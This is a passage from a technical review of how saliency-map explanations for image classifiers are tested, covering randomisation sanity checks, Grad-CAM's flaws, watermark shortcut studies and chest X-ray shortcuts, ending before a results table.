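Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a deeper objection. A picture from MNIST contains a digit and nothing else, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit. A perfectly good saliency method would then give similar maps for both. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the tester uses. They therefore average over tasks:

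Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the saliency map, M_t a network trained on task t, and M′ a random network. The last factor is the probability that picture x came from task t. Adebayo and colleagues had used only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the picture than a random one would. In one, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle; one network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. A third task paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only the espresso determining the label, and the network reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. In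 the examples they show, it highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks but both photographs for a random network.

These example maps have no similarity scores, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failed check doesn't show that a method is insensitive to the weights in general.

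This reply is less reassuring for someone who wants to use the maps to check a model. Many photographs contain a single, centred object. If even an untrained network's map highlights that object, the map is likely to match the mask whatever the model has learned, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Pictures with two objects, only one of them relevant, make a better test.

### Noise, layer order and similarity scores

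In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that saliency methods rank differently when tested by randomizing the network's weights than when tested by blurring parts of the picture. For the blurring test, they replaced the 30 regions that a map scored highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Guided backpropagation did better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it does worse on the randomization test. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also beat those three methods on the blurring test. LRP passes the output score backwards and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test is imperfect too, because blurring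 creates unusual pictures.

One explanation is that the similarity score rewards noise. For matching windows of two maps A and B,

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is an average, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the second factor is close to zero. A "method" that printed fresh noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score for changing with the model. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so part of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

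The other explanation is that a network with a few random layers still shares a lot with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass, the output can't depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups of units are equally large, but every activation in one is at least ten times every activation in the other. By a theorem in the paper, if random weights give the strong group a positive total contribution, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

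Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. A faithful map should barely change if the model has barely changed. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but should not be used to rank methods that pass it.

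Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing, and randomises from the input upwards. With the noise averaged out, gradient-based methods looked less sensitive to the weights, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version drops pairwise comparison. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

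q = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a map's scores, which is higher when the scores are spread evenly over many values. If entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, q is 0.25.

This second version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing one of the original conclusions. Its rankings are open to doubt, since in some settings it ranked a map of pure noise above real methods. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the setting, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74.

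For every saliency method tested, the maps changed to some degree when the model's weights changed, so every method passes if the map only has to depend on the weights. Nearly every method can pass this yes-or-no test, so it does little to distinguish between them. A tester can instead rank methods by how much their maps change, but the ranking depends on the score used to measure the change.

The test remains in use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a method, SplitLRP, whose maps from before and after randomising the last three layers of the network VGG16 had a rank correlation of about 1.00. Those layers turn features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on them can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores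 the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map in which every sign flips counts as unchanged.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies a more informative version of the test to a weather model. It uses five sets of random weights and also compares each map with the input. If a map resembles the input about as much with random weights as with trained ones, the resemblance is not evidence of learning. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both did well in this study, although in the 2018 experiments their maps had mostly reproduced the input image.

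### Why passing is not enough

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, calls the two randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. They are not sufficient because a method could pass both if it used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator and then output random noise, since the map would still change with every model.

A saliency method can pass a test of model dependence and still mislead. The gradient map of a linear model is its weights, so it depends on the model as directly as possible. Yet in the two-pixel example, this map matched the mask perfectly for the "object only" model, which is not invariant to brightness. A map that depends on the model won't look the same for every network, but an invariant network and a non-invariant one could still have the same map.

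*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper recommends treating a random network as a null hypothesis that any claim about a trained network should beat, but calls this "a low bar". It also notes that saliency maps can be altered without changing a model's predictions.

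### A shift that the network cancels

The randomisation tests change the model and ask whether the map changes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did the reverse: they kept the function the same and asked whether the map stays the same. They added a constant m to every input and adjusted the constant term b in the first layer to cancel it:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

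Everything after this step is identical, so one network's output for a picture always matches the other's output for the shifted copy. The test used a network that classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. Pixel values ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in the original pictures and from −1 to 0 in the shifted copies.

The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both versions. Gradient × input, LRP, and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference image gave different maps. For example, if a whitish object pixel has value 0.8, a black background pixel has value 0, and both have a weight of 2, gradient × input is (1.6, 0), all of it on the object. After the shift, the pixels are −0.2 and −1, and the map becomes (−0.4, −2). The object's share of the total magnitude falls from 100% to 17%, although the output is still 1.6. Someone who compared the maps would conclude that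 the model had started to use the background.

Integrated gradients may have failed because of its reference picture. An all-zero picture is black in the first version and white in the second, so the two maps compare the input with different pictures. With a reference that is black in both, the maps were identical. But the black reference failed when the added constant differed from pixel to pixel, so this fix works only for a uniform shift. PatternAttribution passed with both kinds of shift. Like Haufe and Meinecke's Pattern method, it uses covariances in the data, which a constant shift doesn't affect.

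Guided backpropagation passes this test and failed the original weight test, while Grad-CAM passed the weight test and has a different problem.

### Highlights in areas the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG16 that could not use the bottom of a picture. They permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the lower nine of the last convolutional layer's 14 rows to the rest of the network. The upper five rows still receive information from lower parts of the picture, but the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the output. The network still named the right class for 66.5% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

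They then made two sets of 100 pictures with an animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the strip. They made one set by joining pieces of real photographs and the other with an image generator. For each saliency map, they divided the size of the part in the strip by the size of the whole map, which should give zero. They measured size as the square root of the sum of squared scores.

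| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

A uniform map would score 49%, the square root of 0.24, so Grad-CAM does respond to the restriction. But it still highlights animals that the network could not use.

The cause is the averaging step in Grad-CAM. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 1 at the top and 3 at the bottom, and the last layer gives the top a weight of 2 and the bottom a weight of 0. The gradients are then 2 and 0, which average to 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this average and gets (1, 3), so the bottom is three times as bright as the top, even though only the top affects the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM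 is expected to be positive wherever the picture has some activity, even where the network can't use it. Their experiment shows that training does not remove the problem.

### HiResCAM and the case for overlap

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skip the averaging. Their method multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the feature maps:

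Lᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂Y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) × Aᵏᵢⱼ

In the example above, this gives (2, 0). If the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the score is Y = Σ wᵏᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ + b, and each gradient is the weight wᵏᵢⱼ. The value at each position in the map is then exactly that position's contribution to the score, and the values add up to Y − b.

Many standard networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, average each feature map before the last layer. All positions in a feature map then have the same gradient, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as HiResCAM, apart from scale, and has the same guarantee. Neither method has that guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers.

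Draelos and Carin use this guarantee to separate two uses of IoU, judging a saliency method and judging a model. They argue that IoU is a bad way to judge a method, because the model may really be using the background. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, an accurate map should highlight the tracks and will have a low IoU with the train. But once we have proved that a method shows what the model uses, a low IoU is information about the model. This is the best argument for treating overlap as evidence, and it avoids the circularity of trusting a method because its maps look right.

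In their experiments, Grad-CAM's maps matched the objects in the images better than HiResCAM's, even though Grad-CAM is the less faithful method. They used photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection and versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the averaging step, so that the two methods would differ. Grad-CAM had the higher average IoU on both networks, with 31.8% against 29.1% on ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on DenseNet. Paid volunteers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's to be more focused on the object for most classes. For aeroplanes, 60% of answers favoured Grad-CAM and 14% favoured HiResCAM.

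Draelos and Carin take HiResCAM's low IoU to mean that the networks used the background to some extent. That may be true, but a network that used only a bird's head would also score low. If the head is a tenth of the bird and the map covers exactly the head, IoU is 0.1. Energy in box is 1 in that case, so it suits their argument better.

Even with a proven method, a high overlap needs careful interpretation, because the guarantee covers positions in the last convolutional layer, and each position depends on a much larger area of the picture. In the experiment with the unusable strip, HiResCAM left the bottom 61% of the picture dark, although the network could use all but the bottom 24%. For the same reason, the value at a bright position over a bird may come partly from the water around it.

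The usual display also sets negative values to zero. Suppose a network classifies a photo of a gull on land, and the gull's positions add 3 to the water-bird score while the land subtracts 2. The displayed map lies entirely on the gull, with an energy in box of 1, but replacing the land with water could raise the score by 2 or more. Keeping the negative values would show the land's effect, and the gull's share of the total magnitude would then be 60%. Keeping them doesn't help when the nuisance lies on the object itself, as with the tint classifier.

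## Watermarks on cats and dogs, and what draws a saliency map

One of the best-known cases of a saliency map exposing a shortcut comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They trained a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier on photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the local patterns in eight overlapping areas of a picture and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. They then explained both classifiers' predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For one picture of a horse, the network's map lay on the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map lay mostly on the lower left corner, which contained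 a photographer's watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, which users of the collection had overlooked for almost a decade.

People usually conclude that a saliency map can reveal what a model has learned, including shortcuts nobody was looking for. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents the case as an example of using explanations to find "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

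Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited pictures, using the map to decide what to change. When they removed the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse. Removing the watermark left the neural network's output virtually unchanged. These edits show directly whether each classifier relied on the watermark, at least for the edited pictures.

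The watermark may have lit up because the classifier used it, but lettering in a corner might light up in many maps anyway. The network's map left the watermark dark, which favours the first explanation. However, the two maps came from very different models and different versions of LRP. A cleaner comparison would use the same pictures, network design and saliency method, and change only the link between watermark and label.

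### Three training sets

Clark and colleagues made this comparison in February 2026. They took 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs, all 128 × 128 pixels, and added a pale, translucent logo with some text to some of them. In the shortcut set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, 50% of each had it, and in a third set none did. They trained small convolutional networks on each set, five for each of five random splits. They ran the experiment once with the watermark always at the top centre and once with it in random positions.

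The AUC scores for the random positions show that the first group of networks did use the watermark:

| Trained on | Shortcut test set | Balanced test set | No watermarks in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Balanced set | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A rule based on the watermark alone would have an AUC of 0.80 on the shortcut test set and 0.50 on the balanced one, so these networks used both the watermark and the animal. Their AUC fell most on the balanced set, presumably because a cat with a watermark could outrank a dog without one. The networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on all three test sets, so they did not use the watermark as a shortcut.

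### How much importance falls on the watermark

To score the maps, Clark and colleagues defined the relative importance on the watermark,

RIW = [(1/|W|) Σ_{i∈W} aᵢ] / [(1/D) Σᵢ aᵢ]

where W is the set of |W| pixels that the watermark covers, D is the number of pixels in the picture, and aᵢ is the absolute importance of pixel i, averaged over the three colour channels. A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels are as important as the average pixel. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 corresponds to an energy in box of 0.24, twice the chance level.

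They tested integrated gradients, the closely related Gradient SHAP, deconvolution (which resembles guided backpropagation) and two versions of LRP. LRP-ε divides the score according to the signed contributions of a unit's inputs, and LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately. Two controls, an edge filter and the raw pixel values used as importance scores, involved no model.

Every network received the same 1,440 test pictures, once with the watermark on all of them and once on none. These are the average RIW scores for pictures with the watermark at the top centre:

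| Method | Shortcut training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Raw pixel values | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and training set. So the watermark raised the area's importance score whether or not it had been informative in training. It raised the score most in networks trained on images without watermarks, so ranking the three kinds of network by how brightly the watermark lit up would put the wrong kind first.

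Clark and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in RIW each factor explained. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained between 45% (deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε). The difference between shortcut and balanced training explained at most 3%.

### Five explanations

The researchers considered five reasons why a watermark might receive high importance. It might be informative about the label. It might be a suppressor, which the network uses to cancel noise. It might be an outlier, meaning something the network did not see in training. It might be salient, meaning that its brightness or contrast makes it stand out whatever the model has learned. The fifth possibility is some other property that the experiment did not control, and this makes no definite prediction. The other four predict different patterns for pictures with a watermark:

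| Explanation | Shortcut training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | high | low | low |
| Suppressor | high | high | low |
| Outlier | low | low | high |
| Salient | high | high | high |

The results fit the last row, and Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main cause. But the design can separate these explanations only if just one of them applies. If the networks trained with watermarks treated them as suppressors, and the networks trained without watermarks reacted to them as outliers, all three scores would be high even if salience had no effect.

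The outlier part of this alternative is plausible. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures but only 0.85 on the balanced test set, so the watermark did disturb their predictions. A faithful map should show the source of that disturbance. A bright watermark in these networks' maps is therefore not necessarily an error, although it would still mislead a reviewer who took it as evidence of a learned shortcut.

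The edge filter shows that salience alone can produce an RIW of 1.7, but not that it did so in the networks' maps. A second experiment provides better evidence.

### The same pictures with inverted numbers

Image files usually code black as 0 and white as 1. Clark and colleagues reversed this coding and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the AUC scores hardly changed. If the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned, the watermark's importance shouldn't have changed much either.

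The effect reversed for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, which scored the watermark area lower with the watermark than without it, regardless of training. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal after shortcut and balanced training, but no visible shift after training without watermarks. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

The reversal follows from how three of the methods work. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value when the reference is black. It therefore cannot highlight black pixels, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out. Gradient SHAP multiplies by a similar factor. LRP-ε slightly modifies basic LRP, which *When Explanations Lie* (2019) describes as equal to gradient × input in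 networks made of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

Suppose a watermark pixel has value 0.9, a pixel elsewhere has value 0.3, and both gradients have size 1. Gradient × input then rates the watermark pixel three times as important as the other. In the inverted code, the values are 0.1 and 0.7. If the network still responds to the scene in the same way, both gradients change sign but keep their size, so the watermark pixel is now rated only a seventh as important as the other. Kindermans and colleagues exploited the same dependence on pixel encoding when they added a constant shift to handwritten digits.

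Deconvolution and LRP-αβ seem to respond more to edges, and inverting the code does not move the edges. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) shows that deconvolution partly reconstructs the input picture, whichever class it is meant to explain. *When Explanations Lie* finds that the backward pass of LRP-αβ converges towards a rank-1 matrix. The map then has nearly the same pattern, apart from its scale, whatever signal starts at the output, so the final layers have little influence on it.

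"Salience" therefore covers two different effects here. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ tend to highlight visible structure, while the other three methods tend to highlight large input values. A person sees a white watermark clearly whether white is encoded as a large or a small number, but those three methods highlight it only when the number is large.

The inverted experiment also shows that saliency maps can hide a network's use of a watermark. The shortcut-trained networks still used the watermark, with an AUC of 0.92 on matching data and 0.78 on balanced data. But three of the five methods gave the area less importance when the watermark was there, which a reviewer could have taken as evidence that the networks were not using it.

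### Changing the lightness of the whole picture

The lightness study replaced the watermark with a nuisance that affects every pixel. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and coded each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. In the shortcut set, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. They changed neither class in the baseline set. Networks trained on the shortcut set had an AUC of 0.97 on matching data but 0.64 on balanced data.

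The nuisance has no location, so the researchers compared the importance of the lightness channel with the average over all three channels. In principle, this comparison can detect a shortcut that lies on the object, which an ordinary map of locations cannot. In the shortcut set, darkness indicates an animal and brightness indicates a vehicle. If importance reflected information, both changes should have raised the importance of lightness in the shortcut-trained networks.

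Instead, for four of the five methods, brightening raised the importance of lightness and darkening lowered it, regardless of how the model was trained. Multiplying gradients by pixel values would tend to produce this pattern. Average lightness was 1/3 in the darkened pictures, 1/2 in the unaltered ones and 2/3 in the brightened ones, so with equal gradients, brightened pictures would get twice the lightness score of darkened ones.

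Deconvolution was the exception. In the shortcut-trained networks it gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, and in the other networks it showed no noticeable difference. A method that tracks information should behave this way. But the effect was small, and it is odd that it came from the method whose maps are, in theory, closest to a copy of the picture.

### How far the conclusion reaches

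The 3% figure understates the effect of shortcut training because it is a share of the total variance across pictures with and without watermarks, and most of that variance comes from whether the watermark is present. A reviewer would usually care about pictures with the watermark. For those, the published averages and standard errors allow a rough estimate of how well RIW separates shortcut from balanced training. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the AUC is about 0.7 for integrated gradients and 0.75 for LRP-αβ. The RIW scores are averages over five networks, so maps from a single network would probably separate the two less well.

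The difference also had the right sign for every method. The average RIW was higher after shortcut training than after balanced training, by about 7% for deconvolution and 19% for LRP-αβ. Clark and colleagues accept that informativeness and novelty cannot be dismissed completely. Novelty had the larger effect. The difference between balanced training and training without watermarks explained 10% to 33% of the variance. The maps therefore did depend on the networks, but in ways that gave little help in determining whether the watermark was a shortcut.

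Taking absolute values may have hidden some information. Suppose a watermark adds 0.2 to one network's dog score in every picture, but adds 0.2 to another's in half the pictures and subtracts 0.2 in the rest. The absolute scores are identical, but the signed averages are 0.2 and 0. In the earlier study, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water, and that in some pictures the sails received negative scores for covering the horizon. An absolute map would have shown that the sails were important, but not that they lowered the boat score.

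The result is also limited because the five methods did not include the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or occlusion, and the networks were small CNNs on easy two-class tasks. Methods can behave quite differently on other data. On brain scans with known answers, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) found that LRP highlighted irrelevant areas and Grad-CAM often missed the right place, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, did consistently well.

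Defenders of saliency maps can also point to experiments that visual salience does not easily explain. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. They computed LRP maps for the same set of frames at each of 200 saved stages of training. The ball became important first, then the paddle, and after about 40 rounds of training, the tunnels that good players dig at the sides of the wall. The maps changed even though the frames, including their brightness and edges, stayed the same. The tunnels were black because their bricks had been cleared, and black pixels could receive importance only because the researchers used a special rule in the first layer.

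The same researchers grouped the neural network's saliency maps of PASCAL VOC pictures by similarity and found that it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square. This padding was mostly plain blue sky, with almost no structure for an edge detector to pick up. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. Brightness could still have contributed to the maps, since sky is often bright.

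*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which developers of LRP co-wrote, tested saliency methods on networks that answer questions about a picture, so the relevant object depends on the question as well as the picture. LRP, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were the most accurate at finding that object, and deconvolution and Grad-CAM the least. This favours LRP and integrated gradients, but it does not show that they can detect a shortcut.

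A small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), using a network trained on pictures with a marker at a fixed spot, comes closer to a direct counterexample. On marked pictures, the map's peak fell on the marker in 96% of pixel-level saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On clean pictures, which had no marker to stand out, the peak still fell on that spot in 56% of pixel-level maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps, so the marker's salience alone is unlikely to explain the result.

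These results are compatible with those of Clark and colleagues. The textbook scored the peak of each map rather than the average importance of an area, and its methods included Grad-CAM, which the watermark study did not test. The strength of the shortcut may also matter, since Clark and colleagues' networks could use the animal as well as the watermark. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a design that prevents this by reassigning labels, which weakens the original signal until the network needs the watermark to do well.

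*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the strength of the shortcut by placing a patch on a growing fraction of the training pictures of dogs. As that fraction grew, networks more often mistook patched ships for dogs. The method highlights the parts of training pictures that contributed to such a mistake, and the share of highlighted pixels inside the patch also rose. This suggests that the maps tracked what the networks had learned, but part of the rise may have occurred simply because the training picture being examined is more likely to contain a patch when more dogs have one.

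### Checking a nuisance that lights up

The networks trained on balanced data are the most instructive for checking invariance. Four of the five methods gave the watermark 1.7 times the average importance, yet these networks did equally well with and without it, so rejecting them because of their maps would have been a mistake. Haufe and colleagues had already warned that attention to suppressors can cause such mistakes, but here the appearance of the test picture seems to have been a larger cause.

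An RIW of 1.8 means little without knowing what a network that lacks the shortcut would score on the same pictures. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, proposed judging saliency methods by comparing pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and found that some methods were more prone to false positives than others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses a similar comparison to check a model. It ranks image regions by importance for three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the nuisance itself. If a region is bright only because it is salient, it should rank high for all three. The comparison requires enough balanced data to train the second model, and anyone with that data can also use it to measure accuracy directly.

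Otherwise, the tester can edit the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, and see whether the output changes. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gives this approach some support. It compared ways of removing shortcuts from trained networks and found that adding edited pictures to the training data was the most consistently effective. Grouping pictures by their LRP maps, as in the aeroplane example, worked poorly when the features were complex or exceptions to the shortcut were rare.

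A saliency map can also match a doctor's outline without showing what the network uses to make its diagnosis. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue. The map may highlight them for that reason, whether or not the network relies on them.

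## Chest X-rays, expert masks and accuracy under shift

Chest X-rays are useful for testing whether it matters that a saliency map matches a doctor's outline. Experts have marked signs of disease on thousands of them, and the same diseases appear in collections from different hospitals. Researchers can therefore measure both how well a map matches the marked region and how well the model performs when the nuisance changes. Two well-known studies did only part of this, using maps to argue that X-ray models had learned to recognise where an image came from.

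In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its activation maps, which are closely related to Grad-CAM, were strongest in the image corners. In some X-rays, they highlighted a metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side.

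These maps show how a network can recognise a hospital, but they come from a different network than the one that detected pneumonia. The pneumonia network's AUC scores are better evidence about it, and they show that part of its success came from telling the hospitals apart. It scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

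Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from these hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The size of that fall is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

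DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Many published COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. Networks trained this way lost half their predictive performance on outside data. Their saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the side markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The maps used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images.

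DeGrave and colleagues checked these suspicions by editing X-rays. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.6 for the positive one and rose by 13.9 for the negative one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, at most four had a larger effect. They also warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there as well. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either source, and sex may be related to the disease in both.

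In these two studies, the researchers saw signs of a shortcut in the saliency maps and confirmed it with other experiments. Neither team measured whether networks whose maps highlight the relevant regions more accurately lose less accuracy under shift.

### Three tasks in which the nuisance reverses

Viviano and colleagues started from the assumption that good saliency maps and good generalisation go together, and tested it in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. They used three tasks, each with a mask for every relevant image and a nuisance whose correlation with the label reverses after training.

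The first task is to classify synthetic pictures by whether they contain one cross or two, in any position. Every training picture also has a small box in a bottom corner, on the right if there are two crosses and on the left if there is one. The sides swap in the validation and test pictures, so a network that used only the box would have an AUC of 0. The masks cover the crosses.

In the second task, the network has to detect an enlarged heart. The X-rays come from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart come from PadChest and 90% of the others from the NIH. In validation and testing the proportions reverse, so a rule based on the site alone would be right 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. The mask is a circle that leaves out the edges of the picture, where the two sites visibly differ, rather than an expert's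 outline of the heart.

The third task is to detect pneumonia in X-rays from a challenge dataset. The nuisance is the view, which is whether the rays passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases have one view, and in validation and testing 90% have the other. For this task, experts had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The training sets are small by current standards, with 500 synthetic pictures, 5,542 X-rays for the heart task and 2,696 for pneumonia.

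### Five ways to train with a mask

Viviano and colleagues compared five methods that use the masks with ordinary training of an 18-layer ResNet. Three of the methods need a copy of each picture in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled, which destroys any pattern there but keeps the overall range of brightness. At test time, every network gets whole pictures and no mask.

- *Masked* trains an ordinary classifier on the masked copies only.
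- *ActDiff* (activation difference) trains on whole pictures and adds a penalty, λ‖φ(x) − φ(x_masked)‖, for any difference between the representations of a picture and its masked copy.
- *Adversarial* trains a second network to tell the representations of whole pictures from those of masked copies, and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable.
- *GradMask* penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores at every pixel outside the mask.
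- *Right for the Right Reasons* (RRR) penalises the gradient of log p₀ + log p₁ at the same pixels, where p₀ and p₁ are the predicted probabilities of the two classes.

ActDiff therefore trains for pairwise invariance to whatever lies outside the mask, and Adversarial trains for marginal invariance. GradMask and RRR do not directly constrain the representation. They penalise something close to the gradient map itself, so if good maps led to good generalisation, these two methods should benefit most.

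RRR has a weakness when there are only two classes. Let z be the difference between the class scores, so that p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of log p₀ + log p₁ with respect to z is 1 − 2p₁, and this factor multiplies the gradient that RRR penalizes. If the network gives both classes equal probability, the penalty is zero, even if z depends heavily on pixels outside the mask. GradMask's penalty does not have this factor.

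For each method and task, the researchers chose the settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ, that did best on the validation data. They then trained ten networks from different random seeds. For each network, they made saliency maps for 100 test pictures with input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, and computed the IoU between each map and the mask.

### Overlap and accuracy

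On the synthetic task, ordinary networks learned the position of the box and ranked the validation images backwards. All five mask methods prevented this, although GradMask and RRR trained unstably and never reached the best scores. Networks with a higher IoU generally had a higher AUC, but the Masked networks classified well even though their saliency maps still highlighted the box.

The X-ray tasks gave a different result. The table shows averages over the ten networks.

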